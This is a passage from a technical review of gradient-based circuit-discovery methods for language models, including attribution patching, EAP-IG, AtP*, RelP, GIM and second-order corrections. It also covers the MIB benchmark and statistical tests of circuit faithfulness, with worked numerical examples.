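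On the name task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to the real patching scores for individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP layer, where a patch makes a larger change. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each component takes it as input, so the effect of a change also depends on its size relative to the rest of the stream.

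### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to connections and called it edge attribution patching. To score the connection from component u to component v, they multiply the change in u's output by the gradient with respect to v's input. Since v's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, adding a small amount to u's contribution has the same effect on v as adding it to the total, so the same gradient can be used for every connection into v. Scoring all 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small therefore takes the same three passes as scoring its 144 heads. The circuit consists of the connections with the largest absolute scores.

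Edge attribution patching recovered the hand-built circuits for the name task and the year task ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") better than ACDC did, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function. When Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on the Python task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects and were about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the output measure followed a curve that bent downwards between the clean and corrupted values, so the gradient at the clean end overstated the full change.

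A rough estimate can still score higher than ACDC on this test, which measures only whether a circuit's connections rank above the others. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-built circuits are also an imperfect standard. They recommend using both methods, because running ACDC on the connections kept by edge attribution patching gave better results than edge attribution patching alone.

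The method can't use KL divergence, the measure that worked best for ACDC. The divergence is at its minimum of 0 on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and every score would be zero too.

### Averaging the gradient along the way

A flat stretch in the output measure causes the same problem. For example, if f(a) = min(a, 1), with a = 3 on the clean prompt and a = 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is a drop of 1.

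| Where we take the gradient | Gradient | Estimated drop (gradient × 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean value, a = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted value, a = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Average over a = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | 1/3 | 1 |

At the clean value the function has levelled off, so the gradient is close to zero and the component seems useless. At the corrupted value the gradient is accurate for the first step but doesn't reflect the levelling off. An estimate of zero is correct for the redundant sum min(1, a + b), where removing one term leaves the output unchanged, but it is wrong here because the component is necessary.

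Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for scoring a network's inputs, averages the gradient along the whole path between the two values. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this average times the distance is exactly the change in output. Using a finite number of points generally only approximates that change. The three points in the table happen to give the exact answer, but two evenly spaced points (0.75 and 2.25) would give 1.5, and ten would give 0.9.

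Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens at the model's input, and take gradients on each blend:

score of u→v = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · average of the gradient at v's input over m blends

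Blend number k is the corrupted embedding plus k/m times the clean embedding minus the corrupted one, with the subtraction done first. Changing the input changes every activation in the model, so the same m runs can be used to score every connection. But a real patch changes only one connection, so the blends don't follow the path of any particular patch, and the score isn't exact even with many steps. Following each component's path would need separate runs for each component.

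Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much computation as edge attribution patching. Two steps were too few for the year task, but any number above two worked about equally well on the three tasks they checked. The blends also make KL divergence usable, because the model's output on a blend differs from its output on the clean prompt.

They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching, higher than edge attribution patching's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking of all the connections agreed less well with real patching than edge attribution patching's ranking did. EAP-IG did better on the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

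Leaving out one connection can make a circuit unfaithful. On a task where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, edge attribution patching produced completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 connections, because it scored the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low. The other methods ranked that connection highly. On the name task, however, neither gradient method matched real patching when the measure was the logit difference. Their circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

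### Finding the right parts without the behaviour

Many earlier studies judged a circuit-finding method by how much its circuits overlapped with hand-built ones. Hanna and colleagues checked whether this overlap predicts faithfulness. For the name task, they took the smallest circuit from edge attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the hand-built circuit. Its faithfulness was 0, and that of the equivalent circuit for the year task was 0.51.

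The score of zero may be partly due to the hand-built circuit, which leaves out the MLP layers. Comparing a method's results with that circuit gives no credit for finding MLP connections, but the faithfulness test corrupts every connection the method missed, including any in the MLP layers. Even so, a list containing nearly all the known heads reproduced none of the behaviour.

They also tested circuits found for one task on other tasks. Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated (0.86), largely because circuits with almost nothing in common failed on each other's tasks and very similar circuits succeeded. Moderate overlap was less informative. One circuit completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems", and another names the country that a capital belongs to. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 58% appear in both. The category circuit had a faithfulness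 of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with real patching in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 12 billion weights. They focused mainly on false negatives, which are important components with low scores. False positives are easy to catch by patching the top-ranked components directly, but this check misses false negatives because it leaves out low-scoring components. They found two common causes of false negatives.

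One failure case is saturated attention. A head converts its relevance scores into attention weights with softmax, the same function that turns logits into probabilities. Suppose only two tokens compete, and one scores 8 higher than the other. Its weight is 0.9997, and the gradient of that weight is only about 0.0003, because softmax is nearly flat there, much as min(a, 1) is flat when a is above 1. If the corrupted value puts the token's score 2 below the other's, its weight falls to 0.12. The actual drop is 0.88, but multiplying the gradient by the change of 10 gives an estimate of 0.003, which is about 260 times too small.

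To fix this, Kramár and colleagues compute the exact attention weights that patching each query or key would produce. They then multiply the change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. They still use a linear approximation for the rest of the network. The extra work for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component raises the logit difference by 2.0 directly but lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 2.0 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the true total.

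To find such components, a procedure called GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the scores and divides by the number of layers minus one. Suppose the component above is in the first of four layers and its indirect effect runs through the third. The four scores are then 0, 0.02, 2.0 and 0.02, and GradDrop gives 2.04 / 3 = 0.68. That is more than three times the true effect, but the component is now high enough on the list for someone to check it.

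The two repairs together are called AtP*. In Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the exact softmax step. GradDrop recovered three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its low estimate needs another explanation.

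GradDrop is also the part that needs the most computation. A 40-layer model needs 40 extra backward passes, or about 20 if the calculation reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for single pairs of prompts. Averaging over many prompts already removes much of the problem, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared methods by how many forward passes each needed to find and confirm the most important components, and did not measure how closely the sizes of the scores matched those from real patching.

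### Changing the backward pass

A backward pass multiplies the gradients of all the operations between a component and the output. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces some of these gradients but still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) take the replacements from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

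For a neuron's nonlinear function, RelP uses the output divided by the input. In the example of min(a, 1), this ratio is 1/3 at the clean value of 3. Multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an effect of 1, which is exactly right, but only because the corrupted value is 0. If the corrupted value were 2, patching would change nothing, and the ordinary gradient would correctly give 0, but RelP would give 1/3.

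Other rules treat the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the attention weights as constants, and halve the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of name prompts in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were largest for MLP layers and the residual stream. A method could have a high correlation and still overestimate or underestimate every effect by the same factor, because correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall together.

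Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP was about as faithful as integrated gradients on circuits of learned features in a small Pythia model, and required less computation. However, the S-inhibition heads in the name circuit work by changing where the name movers attend, and a score that treats attention weights as constants leaves out that effect.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which keeps the gradient through the attention weights but modifies it. Unlike the other methods, GIM aims to estimate what would happen if several components were missing together.

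Suppose a head gives three tokens attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and copies values of 1, 1 and 0 from them. Its output is 1. Removing the first token's relevance score moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. Only removing both scores lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. It is the redundant sum from earlier, but within a single attention head. Real patching and attribution patching both give each score an effect of zero, so a more accurate estimate of patching would still miss the scores' joint effect.

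GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which spreads the attention more evenly. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 raises the 0.01 to about 0.066. The gradient then reflects more of the effect of moving attention to a token with a different value. Edin and colleagues had no derivation for this adjustment and chose it because it approximated joint ablation well in experiments.

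Layer normalisation also hides a component's importance, because removing the component usually shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that this rescaling is one of the ways models compensate for a missing head on ordinary text. The compensation was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. GIM removes the effect of rescaling from the score by treating the scaling factor as a constant, as RelP does.

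GIM's last modification corrects the estimate when two values that depend on the same input are multiplied. Suppose an input X = 3 produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient of 20X² at X = 3 is 120, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives an estimate of 360, because this counts the full 180 once for the query and once for the key. GIM halves the gradient, which gives the correct 180.

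Halving is exact only when the replacement value is zero. If the corrupted prompt gives X = 2, the product falls from 180 to 80, a drop of 100. The ordinary gradient estimates 120 and the halved gradient estimates 60, so the correction doubles the error from 20 to 40. RelP's rule for multiplication has the same weakness. The clean and corrupted prompts usually differ in only one detail, so many activations will change by much less than their full size.

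GIM achieved the best results on the circuit-finding part of MIB when Edin and colleagues tested it. That test ablates many connections together, and GIM is designed to predict the effect of doing so. GIM does much worse at predicting the effects of single patches.

### Adding the curvature

Adding the next term of the Taylor expansion can also improve the estimate. For 20X², the second derivative is 40. When X moves from 3 to 0, the new term adds ½ × 3² × 40 = 180 to the first estimate of −360, which gives the correct change of −180. When X moves from 3 to 2, it adds 20 to the first estimate of −120, which gives the correct change of −100. Unlike halving, this works for both replacement values.

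Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the correction to components of language models:

corrected estimate = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, g is the gradient, and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives. Differentiating g · δ in a second backward pass gives the product Hδ without calculating the whole table.

The Hessian must cover everything between the component and the output. Correcting with only the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function produced errors of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as the neuron's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

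A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, because the curvature varies along the way. The correction is also zero for min(a, 1) at a = 3, where the function is flat. Zhang and Wang therefore offer a version that divides the change into several steps and corrects each one. For smooth functions, the bound on the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects:

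| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 | 54.71 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 | 34.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 | 77.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | Not run | 30.56 |
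| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82 | 56.97 | 56.93 | Not run | 89.50 |

The five-step correction removes most of the error on the name task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a one-step correction more than doubles the error, and five steps bring it only slightly below the original. On factual questions, every method leaves large errors. The integrated gradients here are too slow for the larger models because they follow a separate path for each head, whereas EAP-IG uses blended prompts. Zhang and Wang tested GIM on 13 combinations of model and task, and it was worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of them. This might be expected, since GIM was designed for joint ablation.

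The correction also changes which heads are selected. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest real effect on the name task, but attribution patching ranks it 27th because it underestimates the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves the head up to 12th, so a circuit of the 20 top-ranked heads now includes it.

Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the components whose estimates look unreliable. Their reliability score divides the size of the curvature term by the size of the first estimate. In the example of moving from 3 to 0, the score is 180/360 = 0.5. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the components it flagged were false alarms. On the name task in GPT-2 small, a lower cut-off of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

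### When to run the patch instead

The main objection to the second-order correction is the amount of computation it requires. Attribution patching uses one backward pass for all components, but the correction needs a forward pass and two backward passes for each component. Actually patching a component takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so by this count it is the better way to measure a particular component's effect.

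Timings support this. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) scored all 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. They applied the second-order correction and integrated gradients to only 256 neurons per layer and used plain attribution patching for the rest. The table gives their results for the name task, where the error is the total size of the mistakes divided by the total size of the real effects.

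| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.474% | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, then real patches for the largest scores | 1.292% | 2.61 |
| AtP*, then real patches for the largest scores | 1.286% | 3.46 |
| One-step correction | 1.321% | 18.69 |
| Five-step correction | 1.313% | 169.23 |
| Integrated gradients, 8 steps | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 2.69 |
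| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than patching all 14,336. On a factual task, patching every neuron took 53 seconds, less than a third of the time for the five-step correction. The exact times depend on the hardware and the code, but the gap is large. The errors are far smaller than in the previous table because this measure covers every neuron in a layer, while the previous one covered only the five most important components.

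Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues propose, first runs real patches on 64 neurons chosen from across the whole range of scores and finds the median error of their estimates. It then shifts every unpatched neuron's estimate by that amount and patches another 192 neurons, those with the largest scores. This works when the errors on a prompt mostly have the same sign. Across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with patching only the neurons with the largest scores for the same amount of time.

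The 64 neurons have to be representative. Results got worse in eight of nine settings when the median error was taken from the highest-scoring neurons instead. Carrying errors over from earlier prompts is also risky, because it reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual questions in two models but raised it by 52% on the name task in one of them.

Attribution patching is a very good choice for a first search over neurons or connections. At the speeds in the table, it scores one layer on 100 prompts in about half a minute, while real patches take three and a half hours. Nanda recommends using it to generate hypotheses and then checking them with real interventions, which is feasible because the top-ranked components are few enough to patch individually.

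Real patching is the better starting point for whole layers or the residual stream, where there are few components and the gradient estimates are poor. It is also practical for whole heads in a model as small as GPT-2 small. If the researcher must not miss an important neuron, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the components that attribution patching ranked low. Comparing the groups that include a given component with those that don't gives an upper limit on that component's effect, at a chosen level of confidence. The calculation assumes that the components' effects roughly add up.

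Identifying redundant components requires real patches of several parts at once. Attribution patching sometimes flags these components by accident. Nanda points out that the output can change sharply partway through a patch and then recover as backup heads respond, so the gradient may be large even when the full patch has no effect. But a large gradient doesn't show which other component is the backup, so finding it still requires patching the two together.

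## From scores to a circuit: a shared benchmark and tests across prompts

Patching and its gradient estimates give every connection a score, but choosing which connections to keep requires a further rule. If the scores are averages over many prompts, the resulting circuit may not describe what the model does on any one of them.

### Choosing connections from a list of scores

Suppose a network's input feeds two heads, A and B. Head A sends 0.8 straight to the output and another 0.3 to the output through B. Head B also passes on 0.9 that it gets directly from the input. The output is the sum of these, 2.0, and it would be 0 if every connection carried its corrupted value. Corrupting one connection at a time gives these scores:

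| Connection | Score |
|---|---|
| B → output | 1.2 |
| Input → A | 1.1 |
| Input → B | 0.9 |
| A → output | 0.8 |
| A → B | 0.3 |

One rule keeps every connection whose score reaches a threshold, so the size of the circuit depends on the scores. Another keeps the top n connections, which fixes the size in advance. Neither rule takes into account whether the connections join up. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy construction that does, starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into something already in the circuit.

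| Rule | Connections kept | Circuit's output | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.5 | All except A → B | 1.7 | 0.85 |
| Top two | B → output, input → A | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy, two connections | B → output, input → B | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The top two connections have the highest scores but do nothing together, because B receives no clean input and A's output isn't passed on. The greedy rule passes over input → A because A isn't in the circuit yet, but it can still add connections that do nothing. Its third choice would be A → output, which is useless until input → A is added. Hanna and colleagues therefore finish by deleting any component that has no incoming connections or no outgoing ones.

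The rule must also cover negative scores. Ranking by signed score leaves out connections that push towards the wrong answer, so the circuit does the task better. Ranking by absolute value keeps them, which makes more sense if the aim is to copy the model's behaviour.

### A benchmark for scoring methods

Mueller and colleagues built MIB to compare scoring methods under the same conditions. It has four tasks for circuits: the name task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour (the question contains the answer), and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The benchmark uses only the 11 pairs of model and task where the model performs well. Every prompt has a fixed corrupted partner. There is also a private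 test set, in which the name task uses names and objects that are not in the public data.

To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary circuit size, Mueller and colleagues build circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit with a share k of the connections, the two measures are

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is high when circuits do the task well. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is 0 when circuits of every size match the model's logit difference. The benchmark ranks connections by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

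Random scores give a CMD of about 0.75, as we would expect if a random circuit does nothing until it contains more than half the model. The first half of the range would then contribute 0.5, and the second half would contribute 0.25 if faithfulness rose linearly from 0 to 1. CMD depends little on small circuits, because those below a tenth of the model cover only a tenth of the range. A method whose circuits had a faithfulness of 0.7 up to that size and 1 afterwards would score 0.03, as good as several of the leading methods on the name task in GPT-2 small.

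The table averages the published scores over the 11 pairs. The last column is for a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to do the name task with a known circuit. This column gives the probability that a connection in that circuit outranks one outside it, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Scoring method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) | Known circuit |
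|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.81 |
| Edge attribution patching with mean values | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, with integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
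| Random scores | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs comes first on both measures, but its lead over plain edge attribution patching is small on CMD. Using mean values works less well than using values from the corrupted prompt, partly because the test uses corrupted prompts. The neuron methods are at a disadvantage because keeping a neuron counts as keeping a share of all its component's outgoing connections. Information flow routes, which don't ablate anything, score a connection by how similar the sender's output is to the receiver's input.

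The ranking changes in the model with the known circuit, where the method that ranks first overall does slightly worse than plain edge attribution patching. So a method that produces more faithful circuits is not necessarily better at finding the right connections, although one small, specially trained model is weak evidence about which method finds them best.

Real patching of every connection was practical for only three pairs. It had the best CMD on the name task in GPT-2 small (0.02), but on the same task in Qwen it scored 0.49, against 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for real patching because it is slow, which may partly explain the high Qwen score. They also point out that even exact scores for single connections may not predict the effect of removing thousands together. A method that learns a mask over all connections at once scored 0.20 on Qwen's colour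 questions, against 0.08 for EAP-IG, even though it should avoid this problem.

Edin and colleagues object that CMD penalizes methods that correctly find negative components. Suppose five connections contribute −3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 to a logit difference of 4. Ranking by absolute value puts the −3 first, so a circuit of one connection has a faithfulness of −0.75, which is further from 1 than an empty circuit's. A method that missed the negative connection would have a faithfulness closer to 1 at that size. A circuit containing only the negative connection is a poor copy of the model, but its low faithfulness results from the order of selection and doesn't mean that the attribution score was wrong.

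### Later results on the benchmark

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which three teams entered eight methods. One entry averaged the scores from three versions of edge attribution patching and a learned mask. On the name task in GPT-2 small, its CPR was 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, so it was better at picking out connections that favour the right name. Its circuits were no closer to the model, since both methods had a CMD of 0.03. On the colour questions in Qwen, averaging improved CMD from 0.08 to 0.04.

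Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the EAP-IG scores and changed the selection rule. They recomputed the scores on ten samples of prompts. In GPT-2 small, 9.1% of the connections had a positive score on some samples of the name task and a negative score on others. Dropping connections with inconsistent scores raised CPR in all six settings they tested. But it made CMD worse in four of the six, and on the name task in Qwen, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Some of the connections that change sign may contribute to the task differently from prompt to prompt, in which case removing them gives a stronger circuit that is less like the model.

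They also replaced the greedy rule with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set with the highest possible total score. The totals were much higher, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. On the validation prompts, CMD on the name task fell from 0.041 to 0.037 in GPT-2 small and rose from 0.056 to 0.065 in Gemma. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are now what limits faithfulness. One reason is that the total counts each path once for every connection along it. In the network with heads A and B, for example, the five scores add up to 4.3 although the output is only 2.0. Maximising the total therefore doesn't necessarily maximise what the circuit can do, even when every score is exact.

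### What adding up over words conceals

Most automatic methods add up each connection's scores over all the words in a prompt before ranking the connections. Scores of opposite sign then cancel, and a small effect at many words can outrank a large effect at one. Averaging over prompts can mislead in the same two ways.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured both problems on the name task in GPT-2 small. Stopping positive and negative scores from cancelling across words changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%. Using a different sample of prompts with the same calculation changed only 3.9%. Ranking connections by their largest score at any single word, instead of by their total, changed 17.5%.

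Their alternative scores every connection separately at every word. It also scores the links between words, through which a head at one word uses keys and values from earlier words. For each of these links, it replaces a single query, key or value, recalculates the head's output exactly and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient. This raises the number of connections in GPT-2 small from about 32,000 to an average of about 593,000 per name prompt.

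Prompts of different lengths don't line up word by word, so Haklay and colleagues divide each one into labelled spans, such as the event, the starting century and the starting year. "War" and "Black Plague" then count as the same position. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, define and apply the spans. It put all four digits of the starting year in one span when given only the text. When also given a list of the tokens with large gradients, it separated the century from the last two digits, as human researchers had done, and the small circuits became more faithful.

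On the year task, the position-aware circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of that gain comes from how connections are counted, because an ordinary circuit has to keep a connection at every word or at none. That restriction is also the objection to ordinary circuits, which include a head throughout the sentence when it may matter only at the second "John". The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, so Haklay and colleagues had to treat "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" as separate datasets. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small handles the two orders differently, so the separation probably helps.

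### Does the same circuit turn up on other prompts?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. Each prompt's circuit contains the 10% of components with the highest EAP-IG or RelP scores, and a task's circuit contains the components that appear in at least half of the circuits for its prompts. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

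They then asked what share of a typical prompt's circuit belongs to the task's circuit (reuse), and how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when they remove that task's circuit than when they remove another task's (specificity).

| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
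| Specificity, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and layers are consistent, but nearly the same for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to all six task circuits under EAP-IG. Of these, 14 are MLP layers and three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text, whatever the prompt is about. Because the circuits overlap so much, removing the one for science questions damages addition about as much as removing the one for addition does.

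The test may exaggerate this, because Li and Subramani choose components by comparing clean and corrupted prompts but remove them by setting them to zero. An MLP layer could make a contribution specific to addition and also be needed to produce any sensible text. They got the same pattern with mean ablation, which has a milder form of this problem.

Neuron circuits are specific to their task but differ greatly between prompts. In a model with 229,376 neurons, each prompt's circuit has about 23,000, of which only about 900 (a reuse of 3.9%) are also in the task's circuit. Part of the reason is that a fixed 10% will include many neurons that hardly matter and whose ranking is mostly noise. But neurons had much lower reuse than heads and layers at every circuit size from 1% to 30%, so noise doesn't fully explain the difference. Removing the few shared neurons typically made the model lose about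 51 points more of its accuracy than removing a random set of the same size, although on the name task it made no difference. Learned features, tested in one model, behaved much like neurons.

Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits shared only 23% of the heads and layers that appeared in either, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. A layer's place in "the circuit for addition" may therefore depend as much on the use of EAP-IG as on the task.

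### Comparing whole rankings

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) keeps the score of every connection instead of choosing a circuit. It compares two sets of prompts by the rank correlation between the connections' scores on the two sets. For addition in Gemma-2-2B, Sun made 64 sets, one for each combination of digit lengths when both numbers have one to eight digits, and scored about 79,000 connections on each set.

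With a correlation of 0.6 as the cut-off for treating two circuits as equivalent, the sets fall into about five families. In one family both numbers have the same length, in another the lengths differ by one digit, and in the rest the first number is longer, the second is longer, or the second has a single digit. If the model had learned that a + b equals b + a, we would expect it to use the same circuit whether the first or the second number is longer. Gemma's accuracy also changed with the order of the numbers, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

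The number of families depends on the cut-off. At 0.4 there is only one, and most appear between 0.58 and 0.79. Many of the 79,000 connections presumably have scores close to zero, and their order is largely noise, so a moderate correlation doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms. The match between the families and the model's accuracy is better evidence of different mechanisms, though it is still a correlation.

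Sun found a similar match in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding parentheses to expressions such as "not not True" doesn't change their value, but it changed the model's scores and lowered its accuracy by 40%. In another test, asking two larger models to reason step by step about sports made their scores more alike across random fifths of the same dataset. Random fifths contain the same kinds of question, so the scores may have become less noisy without any change in how consistently the models reason.

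Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to build consistency into the score. They take 100 prompts for a task, write five paraphrases of each and calculate the gradient of the task measure with respect to the weights. Averaging over the paraphrases removes some of the effect of wording. They then find the few directions that account for 95% of the gradients' total squared size, separately for the attention heads in each layer and for the MLP weights. A head scores highly if it has a large share of those directions relative to its number of weights, and if its layer's gradients point the same way across prompts.

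The method computes its scores without corrupted prompts, although it usually needs a wrong answer to compare with the right one. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, corrupting its top-ranked heads reduced performance about as quickly as corrupting those chosen by EAP-IG. For the name task, its top ten heads all belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues identified.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the directions across 12 tasks. Nine heads in the first three layers were important for most tasks. Seven heads in later layers were specific to the name task, and six of those were in the known circuit. These results look more specific than the circuits of Li and Subramani, but the two studies measured different things. MLP layers made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models, while Zhang and colleagues ranked heads and MLP weights on separate scales and tested only the directions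 a task uses. Heads assigned to one task can also affect another. Restoring the directions of two heads assigned to number comparison raised the logit differences of the two number tasks by 0.32 and 0.40, but lowered that of the name task by 0.50.

### Testing a circuit against random ones

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what a random circuit of the same size would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns such comparisons into statistical tests.

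Their test of sufficiency first assumes that the candidate circuit is more faithful than at most, say, 90% of random circuits. The researcher draws 100 random circuits and counts how many are less faithful than the candidate. If the assumption were true, the count would be 96 or more less than 5% of the time, so a count of 96 is enough to reject it. The test is harder to pass when the random circuits are larger. A matching test for necessity checks whether deleting the candidate does more damage than deleting random circuits.

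The minimality test is used to find connections the circuit doesn't need. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the new connections and record how much the score changes. They repeat this to estimate how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score. A connection in the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that. Checking more connections makes a false alarm more likely, so they divide the test's 5% error rate by the number of connections checked.

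This test removes one connection at a time, so it can label two redundant connections unnecessary even when the circuit needs one of them. A failed test is therefore a reason to look for a smaller circuit, but deleting every connection labeled unnecessary may remove too much.

Two stricter tests compare the circuit with the model. For equivalence, each should outperform the other on about half the prompts. This test counts only which did better, so a circuit with large errors can pass if it scores too high about as often as too low. For independence, the model without the circuit should do the task no better on prompts where the full model does well than on other prompts. These two tests and the minimality test assume that the circuit is ideal and reject it only if there is enough evidence against it, so a circuit passes more easily when fewer prompts are used.

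Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two circuits that programmers built into small transformers and four that researchers found in trained ones. The built-in circuits gave the expected results. Among the four found in trained transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated text passed two of the three strict tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed the test of minimality. All four were far better than random, but two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect. None of these tests searches for the most damaging combination of removals, as adversarial ablation does.

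### Averaging prompts or taking them one at a time

Averaging over many prompts partly cancels errors in gradient estimates and the effects of particular names or wordings. It also produces a claim about a task, which other researchers can test on new prompts. A circuit found on one prompt provides no prediction for the next, and someone who looks at enough prompts will find one with a neat explanation.

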